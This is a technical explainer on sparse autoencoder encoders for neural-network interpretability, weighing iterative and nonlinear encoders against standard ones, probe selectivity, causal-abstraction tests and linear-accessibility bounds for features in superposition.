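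The two update rules suggest why this would matter. After matching pursuit has picked a very strong feature, the remainder has no component along that feature's direction. IHT-SAE instead corrects each latent as though it were the only one, so two active latents with similar directions can both correct for the same error and together overshoot. With a very strong feature, even a small overshoot can be larger than the contribution of a weak feature, and the encoder may then keep the wrong latents. A smaller step size would prevent the overshoot but slow every other correction, because all the latents share one step size.

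This explanation fits the table, but Vompa did not test it directly, which could be done by removing the strongest features from Qwen's activations and training again. CLIP and Qwen also differ in many ways besides the spread of their feature strengths. Training difficulty may also have contributed, because the spread in added loss between runs on Qwen was nearly five times as large with 16 steps as with none. On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* improved the language model's predictions, so extra steps are not always harmful for language models.

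### Why a closer reconstruction can preserve behaviour less well

Variance explained depends only on the size of the reconstruction error, e = x̂ − x. The effect on the studied model depends on its direction as well. For a small error, the change in the model's loss is approximately

g·e + ½ eᵀHe,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation vector and H is the matrix of second derivatives. An error along a direction that the later layers ignore costs nothing, while an equally large error along a direction to which they are sensitive can change the prediction. An encoder that minimises squared error makes no distinction between the two.

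Very strong features make the problem worse. If they account for 99.9 per cent of the variance, an SAE can explain that much by reconstructing them accurately, and everything else the model represents is in the remaining 0.1 per cent. This is probably why variance explained hardly changes on Qwen. MP-SAE's advantage there would come from recovering weak features that matter to the model's predictions but contribute little to the total variance.

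On Qwen, IHT-SAE's extra steps didn't improve the reconstruction. This result shows only that a trained encoder with more steps doesn't necessarily find better codes, and it isn't an example of a better reconstruction harming the model.

### Is the encoder the bottleneck?

Costa et al. and Vompa changed the encoder and then trained a new SAE, so none of the results so far separate the effect of better codes from the effect of a different dictionary. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al. tried to separate the two using artificial data, which let them withhold certain combinations of features during training.

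The simplest version has three features in two dimensions, with two active at a time, like the example in the plane. The training data pairs feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. The test uses only that missing pair, and the task is to decide whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. In the larger versions, feature 1 appears only with features from one half of the list in training, and only with features from the other half in the test. An encoder will fail if it has learned to rely on which features usually occur together, but it should succeed if it decomposes each activation vector separately.

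The problem was solvable. When the researchers gave FISTA the true dictionary and ran it separately on each input, a simple classifier trained on the resulting codes was right about 97 per cent of the time on the withheld combinations. This held from 50 features up to 10,000. SAEs did much worse, and their codes gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the activation vectors.

FISTA did little better than a trained SAE's own encoder when both used the SAE's frozen dictionary. Both had an MCC of about 0.15 to 0.4 in the main comparison. The researchers also ran classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary's directions. This method reached an MCC of about 0.75 to 0.95 at moderate sizes. They conclude that the dictionary, not the encoder, is the bottleneck.

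The learned directions were poor. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity between a learned direction and the true one was only about 0.2 to 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. The lengths were right, so the errors were all in the directions. Each input had 10 active features, but the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, of which fewer than 1 in 100 were correct. The TopK SAE activated the right number of latents, but only 3 per cent were correct.

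But the encoder matters more in the paper's appendix results than its conclusion suggests. The main comparison used a single value for FISTA's sparsity penalty. With a better value, FISTA raised the MCC on the frozen dictionary at 5,000 features from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs. FISTA with the true dictionary reached about 0.95, so changing the encoder alone closed roughly a fifth of the gap for those SAEs.

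The TopK SAE with 100 features is a more striking exception. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on this dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87. Yet only about half of the latents that its own encoder activated were correct. In a separate experiment with the same number of features, the TopK encoder's codes levelled off at an MCC between 0.35 and 0.45. The settings may not have matched exactly, but the encoder seems to have become the main limit once the dictionary was good.

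This largely reconciles the paper with the finding that standard encoders fall short. A better encoder helps little when the directions are badly wrong, but it helps considerably when they are correct. O'Neill and colleagues also found this considerable benefit when they supplied the true dictionary. An experiment that replaces the encoder only after training has gone wrong will therefore understate the encoder's importance.

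A learned encoder with more capacity may still fail where a solver succeeds. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder in the three-feature case. Its codes became almost perfect on the combinations in the training data, but it encoded every input from the missing pair as one of the training pairs. One hidden layer is enough to compute all three strengths exactly, as the formula for the plane shows. But training didn't favour that formula, because an encoder that handles only the two training pairs has the same loss. FISTA doesn't depend on familiar combinations in this way, because only its dictionary is learned.

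More data also did little to help the SAEs. With 100 features, classical dictionary learning improved from an MCC of about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK SAEs improved only slightly, even with 100,000 examples, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse.

Vompa says the limits of linear reading could explain these failures. The frozen-dictionary experiment is evidence that they aren't the whole explanation, because FISTA is not a linear reading and it failed on the same dictionaries. The MCC of classical dictionary learning fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features, even with an accurate solver for the codes, so good inference during training does not guarantee a good dictionary.

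### The test on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then tested the methods on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, using dictionaries of 16,384 directions at layer 12. The model's true features are unknown, so they evaluated each method by training classifiers on its codes for eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a text or a person's occupation from a biography.

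| Input to the classifier | Mean accuracy on Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|
| Codes from sparse coding (FISTA with its own learned dictionary) | 95.79% |
| Codes from a TopK SAE | 94.63% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% |

Sparse coding beat the TopK SAE on all eight tasks, by between 0.3 and 2.2 percentage points. It beat the raw activations on six, but by less than 0.2 points on average. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the three accuracies were 92.38, 92.21 and 92.21 per cent. The researchers trained on only 50,000 tokens there, far fewer than O'Neill and colleagues used for GPT-2, so neither the SAE nor the sparse-coding dictionary had much chance to learn.

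The Gemma result shows that solving for each code separately is practical with a fairly large dictionary, and that the resulting codes keep slightly more useful information than a TopK SAE's. It doesn't show whether the gain comes from the solver or the dictionary, because both changed together. The experiment also didn't test the withheld-combination problem on language, because the researchers knew of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text. Raw activations already did so well on these tasks that a nonlinear method had little room to improve on them.

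### How a better encoder could improve the dictionary

The frozen-dictionary experiments suggest that a better encoder may help mainly during training, by improving the directions. The gradient of the reconstruction error shows how. For one input, gradient descent moves each direction dⱼ by an amount proportional to

zⱼr,

where zⱼ is the latent's strength and r is the remainder that the code leaves unexplained. Suppose the dictionary in the plane starts out correct and the true strengths are again 0.4, 1 and 0. The standard encoder returns 0, 0.8 and 0, which leaves a remainder of (0.3, 0.17), partly along d₁. Because latent 1 has a strength of zero, d₁ doesn't change at all. Latent 2 is active, so training moves d₂ towards the remainder. If feature 1 often accompanies feature 2 at low strength, d₂ will tilt towards d₁, and latent 2 will come to stand for a mixture of the two features.

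After two steps of matching pursuit, the code is 0.3, 0.8 and 0. The remainder is half as long, so the pull on d₂ is half as strong. The exact code leaves no remainder, so the correct dictionary doesn't change. An encoder that misses features can therefore move correct dictionary directions away from their true values, and switching to a more accurate encoder afterwards can't restore them.

Several results fit this account. O'Neill and colleagues trained an MLP encoder without access to the true codes or dictionary. It learned better directions than the standard encoder, although its codes were hardly better. MP-SAE avoided feature absorption, which is a fault in the dictionary. Classical dictionary learning solves for the codes accurately throughout training. In the 100-feature experiment, it found directions with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, while the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stalled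 at lower values. But it also updates its directions differently from an SAE, so the accurate codes may not be the only reason it did better.

A direct test would be to train one SAE with an iterative encoder and another with a standard one, freeze both dictionaries, and fit a new standard encoder to each. The benefit of iteration would come from better dictionary directions if the iteratively trained dictionary still gave better results, and from better codes if the advantage disappeared.

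The two approaches can also be combined. At 100 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the TopK SAE's dictionary as the starting point for classical dictionary learning, which then reached an MCC of 0.94 within 5 rounds of updates, compared with about 50 from a random start. This advantage disappeared at 5,000 features, where neither start led to a good dictionary.

### Why the results differ between models

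*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason why no encoder is best in every case. A latent's receptive field is the set of activation vectors for which the latent is active. A latent can represent a concept cleanly only if its receptive field matches the region where the concept occurs, and the form of the encoder restricts the shapes that field can take. Choosing an encoder therefore means assuming something about how the network arranges its concepts.

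For ReLU and JumpReLU, the receptive field is always a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, so these encoders suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from all the others. Feature 1 occupies a 240-degree wedge of the plane, which no half-plane matches. TopK latents compete with one another, so their receptive fields can be more complicated regions that depend on angle. But TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

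Hindupur and colleagues tested both assumptions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. On a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had F1 scores no higher than 0.5, compared with 1 on a separable cluster. In another test, five clusters varied in dimension from 6 to 126. The TopK SAE explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted better because they could activate more latents for higher-dimensional clusters.

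Hindupur and colleagues also built an encoder, SpaDE, to handle both difficulties. It measures the distance from x to a set of learned points instead of taking inner products, and its threshold function lets the number of active latents vary. It achieved an F1 score of 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster. On DINOv2 activations for ten classes of image, its best latents also matched the classes more closely than those of the other SAEs. SpaDE's success on the clusters is unsurprising, since it was designed for exactly those conditions. The concepts in these experiments were also mutually exclusive, while SAEs on language models usually have to separate many features active at the same time. Hindupur and colleagues say that SpaDE would fail where distance does not separate concepts.

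The same reasoning applies to iterative encoders. Matching pursuit suits activation vectors with a few dominant features, or with a hierarchy whose levels are orthogonal. IHT-SAE suits features of more similar strength and, like TopK, lets each input use at most a fixed number of latents. On this account, we should expect a contrast like the one between CLIP and Qwen when two networks arrange their features differently, and researchers should choose an encoder to match the network.

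That advice is difficult to follow because nobody can see the true strengths in a real network. Researchers have to estimate them with an SAE, and the estimate depends partly on the encoder. Vompa notes that MP-SAE favours codes in which a few latents are very strong and the rest fall away steeply. If MP-SAE finds this pattern in Qwen, some of it may come from taking the largest reading first. Qwen also predicts better from MP-SAE's reconstructions, which is independent evidence that the match is good, but this evidence applies to the reconstruction as a whole and not to any particular latent.

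## Why might an encoder be too powerful?

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary-learning methods, which find each code by optimisation or greedy search, before choosing a standard encoder. They chose it because it could handle their 8 billion activation vectors, and because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot access. Better solvers or more hardware can remove the problem of scale, but they would not resolve the worry about strength.

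### The argument and its premises

With its premises written out, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An SAE should find features that the studied network can work with.
2. The network has a limited ability to separate features in superposition. It certainly doesn't solve the exact compressed-sensing problem, which is NP-hard.
3. An encoder with more ability than the network may return features that the network cannot separate.
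4. A standard encoder closely resembles an MLP layer of a transformer, so the two should be about equally able.

It follows that a standard encoder is the safer choice, because the network could probably recover whatever the encoder recovers.

The NP-hardness argument is weaker than it seems, because practical iterative encoders don't solve the exact problem either. They take a limited number of steps, which a deep network could in principle carry out. The objection therefore depends mainly on the comparison between the encoder and an MLP layer.

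That comparison is fair within limits, since a latent of a standard encoder has the same form as a neuron. But it overstates what the network can do with its activations in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a one-layer transformer. They decomposed the activations of its only MLP layer. Little besides linear maps comes between those activations and the model's output scores, so no later neuron takes them as input.

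But two functions can have the same form and different weights. Training can set the encoder's rows freely, whereas the later layers' weights are already fixed. The encoder can also have far more rows than an MLP layer has neurons. The resemblance shows that a neuron of this kind *could* compute what a latent computes, but not that any neuron in the network does. "Cannot access" could likewise mean either that no layer of this type could read the feature, whatever its weights, or that the later layers don't read it with their trained weights. The argument from architecture only supports a claim about what layers of this type could read.

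### Information that no layer reads

An encoder could be too powerful in two different ways. It could recover information that is stored in the activation vector but that no later layer reads. It could also compute something that the network never computes, so that the latent reflects the encoder's computation rather than the network's.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of unread information. In the example, an English language model has one neuron added to some layer. The neuron is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing weights, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input.

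The neuron is still part of the activation vector, so it counts towards the reconstruction error. An SAE can reduce that error by giving the neuron a latent. A standard encoder can read the neuron with one inner product, so limiting the encoder to one linear reading doesn't prevent this. Nobody adds inert neurons to real models, but *Parasite Features* notes that trained models can contain directions that separate inputs by some property even though the model doesn't rely on them.

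A deeper encoder lets an SAE recover more information that the model doesn't read, because it can also detect feature strengths hidden by interference, such as the 0.4 that the standard encoder missed in the plane. If nothing in the later layers separates features 1 and 2, that 0.4 is as inert as the gender neuron.

### Features that the encoder computes

New computation is easiest to see without any superposition. Let a and b be two features that are each either 0 or 1, and let the network store them on separate axes, so that x = (a, b). An encoder with a hidden layer can compute whether exactly one of them is present:

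|a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

No linear probe can do this. Suppose the reading w₁a + w₂b exceeds a threshold t when exactly one feature is present and not otherwise. When neither feature is present, the reading is 0, so t must be at least 0. When only one is present, the reading is w₁ or w₂, so both weights must exceed t. Their sum then exceeds 2t, which is at least t. But w₁ + w₂ is the reading when both features are present, which must not exceed t, so no such weights exist.

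x determines |a − b|, so in one sense x already contains that information. But if no later layer combines a and b in this way, a latent for "exactly one of a and b" represents the result of a computation that only the encoder performs.

An SAE gains little by learning this latent, because its decoder is linear. Suppose the four possible inputs are equally common. The average of x is (½, ½) both when exactly one feature is present and when neither or both are. The latent's value therefore doesn't change the best guess of x, so the latent can't reduce the reconstruction error by itself. If the dictionary already contains the two axes, the reconstruction is perfect and an extra latent only makes the code less sparse. When a and b are rare, "exactly one" is nearly the same as "at least one", which does help to predict x. But a standard encoder can detect "at least one", and separate latents for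 a and b reconstruct x exactly, rarely with both active.

The sparsity penalty favours a latent for "a and b". The table compares a dictionary of only the two axes with one that also contains the diagonal direction (1/√2, 1/√2). All directions have length 1. L1, the usual penalty, is the sum of the strengths.

| a, b | Active latents, two axes | L1, two axes | Active latents, with diagonal | L1, with diagonal |
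|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the one with the diagonal uses fewer active latents and has a smaller penalty. If a and b often occur together and the SAE has a spare latent, training will tend to assign that latent to the pair, whether or not the network treats the pair as a unit.

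A standard encoder can learn this code exactly. The latent for the pair is √2 ReLU(a + b − 1), and the other two are ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), which are both zero when a and b are present together. Each latent takes one inner product, a bias and a ReLU, so a simple encoder can produce features that the network never computes.

Depth makes this easier when strengths vary. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, two separate latents have an L1 of 1.4. Putting the shared part on the diagonal and the remaining 0.6 on the first axis lowers it to about 1.17. The strength on the diagonal is √2 times the smaller of a and b. No single reading with a ReLU can compute this for all strengths, because it would have to stay at zero when either feature grows alone but rise when both grow together. A hidden layer can, since the smaller of a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b). The L1 penalty favors a latent for the pair in both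 kinds of SAE, but only the deeper encoder can compute that latent's strength exactly for all values of a and b.

An iterative encoder that takes its weights from the dictionary always approximates x using the dictionary's directions. If the dictionary contains only the two axes, matching pursuit returns a and b and can't return |a − b|. It can return an invented combination only if the dictionary includes a direction for that combination, as with the diagonal. The main risk with the iterative methods that Bricken and colleagues had in mind is therefore that they recover information the model doesn't read. MLP encoders might also compute something new, because training can fit their hidden layers to almost any function.

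### Is one linear reading too strict a limit?

O'Neill and colleagues reply that a standard encoder is too restrictive, because a transformer's activations come from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. They suggest that an encoder should be as complex as the representations it decodes, and they cite their MLP encoder's better scores as support.

The reply is about how the network produces x, so it doesn't answer an objection about how the network reads x. A long computation can produce a result in a simple format. For example, an image classifier may process a picture through dozens of layers and then pick out the class with a linear reading at the end. We therefore can't infer how deep an encoder needs to be from the number of layers before x.

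The layers after x provide a better argument. O'Neill and colleagues worked at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers, so about three remained. One MLP layer can compute |a − b| with two neurons and write the result to the residual stream, where the next layer can read it along a single direction. An encoder with one hidden layer does much the same. Its computation is therefore still of a kind that the rest of the network could perform, although it has well over twice as many hidden units as one of the model's MLP layers has neurons.

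By the same reasoning, the right limit on the encoder's hidden layers depends on where x is in the network. It would allow several near the start, almost none near the end, and none in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues. The two groups disagree partly because they studied different models. The number of remaining layers also only limits what those layers could compute. We would need experiments to find out whether trained transformers actually read their features linearly.

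Bricken and colleagues wrote of features that the transformer cannot access, while O'Neill and colleagues describe the concern as features that it does not use. Use is the more demanding standard, because a network might be able to read a feature and still ignore it. A standard encoder doesn't guarantee that the transformer uses the features either, since it can learn both the gender neuron and an invented pair. If the concern is use, a simple encoder at best reduces the problem.

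### What researchers learned from probes

Researchers had already argued about how powerful a probe should be. A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled data to predict some property of the input from a network's activations.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed that probes be linear and compared them to thermometers placed throughout the network. A layer can't contain more information about the input than the layer before it, so the pixels already contain all the information about whether a photograph shows a lion. But that information may be hard to use. Alain and Bengio illustrated this by printing a picture of a lion next to the same image as a block of hexadecimal digits. A person could recognize the lion in time to escape only from the picture. On their view, a network's layers put information into a usable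 form, and a linear probe measures how usable that information has become.

They tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks. A linear probe on the input misclassified 99 per cent of validation images. The error was 94 per cent after the first block and 31 per cent after the last, with only one small rise in between. The final layer of such a classifier is also linear, so the probe has the same form as the layer that will use the features. Bricken and colleagues later defended the standard encoder on similar grounds.

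But a successful probe does not show that training put the information there. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio also placed probes on layers with random weights. The probes' error fell from 8 per cent at the input to 2 per cent, so these layers had made the digits easier to read without any training.

Other researchers used probes with hidden layers because a network might encode useful properties nonlinearly. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of these probes' success came from the network and how much from the probe. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. They also built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these tags are random,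 a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
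| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags, so the small gain on the real tags could easily come from the probe's greater capacity. Most of that capacity was also unnecessary, since shrinking the hidden layer to a few dozen units or fewer barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

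The probe with a hidden layer often tagged singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it used its extra capacity to combine separate signs of a plural and of a proper noun. They didn't test this hypothesis by intervening on the model. If they're right, the probe did the supervised equivalent of an encoder inventing "a and b".

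The result was different on a second task, in which the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words, got 89.0 per cent right. A probe with a hidden layer got 92.3 per cent, but it did even better on the random control, at 93.0 per cent. Hewitt and Liang still concluded that a bilinear probe probably misses some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher might reasonably choose a nonlinear probe for it.

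Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy: always use the most accurate probe available. They take the aim of probing to be measuring the mutual information between a representation R and a property T,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Any probe's average prediction loss is at least H(T | R). Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. A simple probe may just underestimate what is there.

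They also objected to penalising memorisation, because much of knowing a language is remembering facts about individual words. And they interpreted the tagging errors differently. They thought the more complex probe showed more faithfully what the representation contains, because it made fewer errors overall.

But Pimentel and colleagues also prove a result that undermines their definition. If a language model gives every word in every sentence a different vector, the sentence can in principle be worked out from the vectors, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. We would then learn only about language from a perfect probe, not about the model. They conclude that researchers should instead study how easily a property can be extracted, but leave others to define ease. Some later work defines it using usable information, which is the information that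 a restricted class of probes can extract.

Their experiments found little difference between the amount of information in a language model's vectors and in those of a simpler baseline. They probed the multilingual version of BERT, a language model from Google, in eleven languages, training 50 deep probes for each estimate and keeping the best. The baseline was fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors yielded more information than the baseline in only five languages, and never by more than 9 per cent. For grammatical dependencies, they yielded more in all eleven, by at most 12 per cent. In several languages the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative, although the true gain cannot be, because the probes had too little data to extract all the information in the vectors.

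This result supports Bricken and colleagues' objection, even though Pimentel and colleagues favour strong probes. If an activation vector identifies the text that produced it, an unlimited encoder could return any property of that text, such as whether it has a prime number of letters. The presence of information in the vector therefore can't distinguish the network's features from other facts about the input, so we need some limit on how the encoder can read that information.

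Researchers did not agree on how to set that limit. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to transmit the labels given the representation. A more complicated probe adds bits, and they report that the measure needs no tuning for selectivity. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representation are equivalent ways of controlling a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a doubt about control tasks. Its method, which obtains labels by prompting the language model, scored 74.5 per cent on random tags. This made its selectivity low, even though other tests suggested that the method learned little. The representation may also help with the random task, in which case selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone.

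Control tasks are still used despite this. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) pairs every probe with control probes of the same architecture, to check that the probe doesn't simply recognise a state's position in the chain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

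### Intervening does not remove the problem

Researchers might avoid this dispute by changing the activations and checking whether the network's output changes as it should, instead of testing whether a reader can extract a property. Causal abstraction is a formal version of this idea. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might implement and an alignment map, which is an invertible function φ from activation vectors to new coordinates, some of which represent the algorithm's variables. The test then has four steps.

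1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and apply φ to both activation vectors.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Map the result back with the inverse of φ and run the later layers on it.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

The proportion of correct outputs is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

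Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if φ can be any function, because a perfect map then exists between any algorithm and any network that meet certain conditions. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to every output, and that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Much as in Pimentel and colleagues' argument, the activation vector identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and supply a vector that produces the required output.

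The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learn to do this. With a nonlinear alignment map, accuracy reached 100 per cent on models with random weights and, on a simpler task, exceeded 80 per cent for a small MLP with random weights. But with a linear map, accuracy on the largest Pythia model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end.

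The nonlinear maps had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences. A map that had found how the model represents sentence structure should have worked for new names, so these maps had probably learned something about the particular names. Testing on new material catches some maps that are too flexible, though Sutter and colleagues also found maps that worked on held-out sentences containing familiar names.

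They conclude that linear maps may miss what the network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can find anything, and that no established principle determines how much to restrict the maps. They are inclined to read the linear results as support for linear representation but say they cannot justify this formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical treatment, accepts the theorem and notes that ruling out the trivial cases requires more than facts about how outputs respond to interventions.

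Linearity doesn't solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* returns to the model with the inert gender neuron and supposes that another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can use the direction halfway between the two. If two prompts differ only in gender, their activation vectors differ by 2 along the inert axis. Replacing the first vector's component along the halfway direction with the second's moves the first vector by 1 along the inert axis and by 1 along the number direction. If that shift is large enough, the verb changes from "is" to "are", and the subject's gender appears to control the verb's number, although the model never connects the two. The paper reports that a standard search with linear maps found such false features in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. Researchers could make the same mistake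 with an SAE latent whose read and write directions differ if they accept it based only on a steering experiment.

### An SAE encoder has no labels

A probe is trained to match labels, and a strong enough one will learn to produce them even if they encode "exactly one of a and b" or are random tags assigned to words. An SAE encoder has no labels and learns only what helps a linear decoder rebuild x from a sparse code. This rules out many of the functions that make a strong probe untrustworthy, including |a − b| in the example. Hewitt and Liang's results therefore don't transfer directly, and an MLP encoder is probably less dangerous than an MLP probe of the same size.

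An SAE with one latent for each training input could also memorise its data, reconstructing every activation vector perfectly with a single active latent. The size of the dictionary does more to prevent this than the simplicity of the encoder. O'Neill and colleagues trained on about 24,000 tokens for each latent, so their SAEs could have memorised only a tiny fraction of the tokens this way. An encoder is more likely to memorise combinations of features, as the MLP encoder did when Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested it on a withheld pair of features. The alignment maps that failed on new names seem to have had the same fault.

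The lack of labels also makes errors harder to detect. A researcher can compare a probe's predictions with the correct labels and run the same probe with random labels. SAE latents from a real network have no correct labels to compare against, and an invented "a and b" can be as easy to describe as a feature the network uses.

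## How much can a single linear reading recover?

How much a standard encoder loses by taking only one linear reading per latent is partly a mathematical question. Suppose a layer with d dimensions stores m features, of which at most k are active at once. The d needed to read every feature's strength depends on the method used to read it, and on whether that method must work on every possible input or only on most of them.

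### Guarantees for every input

Let x = Az, where the strengths in z lie between −1 and 1 and at most k of them are nonzero. A nonlinear decoder can look at all the codes that reproduce x and choose the one whose absolute strengths have the smallest sum. According to a classical theorem of compressed sensing, there are sets of directions for which this method returns the true code exactly, with d only of order k log(m/k). ("Of order" means up to a constant factor.)

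Garg and colleagues worked out the corresponding number for linear accessibility, where each strength must be readable within ε by one inner product. They proved that order k² log m dimensions are enough. They also proved that no choice of directions and probe vectors can manage with fewer than order

(k²/log k) log(m/k).

The two results nearly match, since they differ by little more than a factor of log k.

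The number of dimensions required grows only logarithmically with the number of features, so a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its dimensions and still allow all of them to be read linearly. The number of features active together, k, matters far more. Doubling k roughly doubles the dimensions required for a nonlinear decoder but roughly quadruples those required for a linear one.

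### Where the square comes from

If feature i has direction aᵢ and probe vector bᵢ, its reading is

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other active features. In the worst case all k terms in the sum have the same sign. The total still stays below ε if every inner product bᵢ·aⱼ is smaller than ε/k.

Garg and colleagues show that k² log m dimensions suffice by giving each feature a direction with random entries of ±1/√d and using that direction as the feature's probe vector. Two such directions have an inner product of about 1/√d, so making the inner products k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The factor log m is needed because the inner products of all pairs of features, about m²/2 of them, must stay below the limit at the same time.

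The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold even if a network arranges its features more cleverly than at random and the probe vectors differ from the feature directions. The proof puts all the inner products bᵢ·aⱼ into an m × m matrix, BᵀA. Perfect reading would make this the identity matrix, which has rank m, but the rank of BᵀA cannot exceed d, as in the proof by O'Neill and colleagues. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must also have a high rank. If d is too small, some off-diagonal entry of BᵀA is therefore larger than ε/k, so at least one pair of features interferes by more than that amount.

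A single interfering pair is not a contradiction, because the reading can tolerate an error of ε/k. Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's result to every group of about m/4k features and find that each group contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about how many links a graph must have, then implies that there are enough interfering pairs for at least one feature to have 2k others interfering with it. At least k of these shift its reading in the same direction. When exactly k of those are active at full strength, the error is larger than ε.

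### Adding a bias and a threshold

A standard encoder also has a bias and a threshold function, so a bound on linear readings might not apply to it. Garg and colleagues therefore consider an easier task, where each feature is either present or absent and the reader only has to detect feature i by checking whether its reading exceeds some threshold tᵢ. The same lower bound holds for this task.

The bound for thresholds also applies to an encoder. Suppose σ(w·x + β) is positive exactly when the feature is present, where σ never decreases as its input grows. Then w·x must be larger on every input that contains the feature than on any input that doesn't, so a threshold on w·x would separate the two groups just as well. Adding a bias and an activation function therefore does not reduce the order of growth with k.

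This result covers ReLU and JumpReLU. It doesn't strictly cover TopK, because a latent's effective threshold there depends on the other latents' readings. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* still uses the result to classify standard SAEs in general, including TopK, as linear decoders.

An activation function can also greatly reduce the average error, even if it hardly improves the worst case. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two rarely active features that share a single dimension. Any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but with a ReLU the unexplained share approaches zero as the features become rarer. Let x = z₁ − z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the features' strengths and are never negative. Then ReLU(x) equals z₁ and ReLU(−x) equals z₂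 unless both features are active. If each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 1 input in 10,000. These rare inputs rule out a guarantee for every input but add little to the average error.

### A million features, a hundred of them active

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives a numerical illustration with m = 10⁶ and k = 100. For nonlinear recovery, the formula gives

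k ln(m/k) = 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions.

For linear recovery, it gives

(k²/ln k) ln(m/k) = (10,000/4.61) × 9.21 = 20,000 dimensions.

A typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions, well above the number needed for nonlinear decoding and far below the number needed for linear decoding. By this estimate, the layer could store a code that a nonlinear decoder can recover in full but a linear one cannot.

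These numbers are approximate. The theorems determine how the required dimension grows but leave out a constant factor. The illustration sets that factor to one in both cases and ignores the permitted error ε. For the nonlinear case, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in simulations that sparse recovery began to work at about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions, which suggests a constant of about two. That would raise 920 to about 1,840, still less than half of 4,096.

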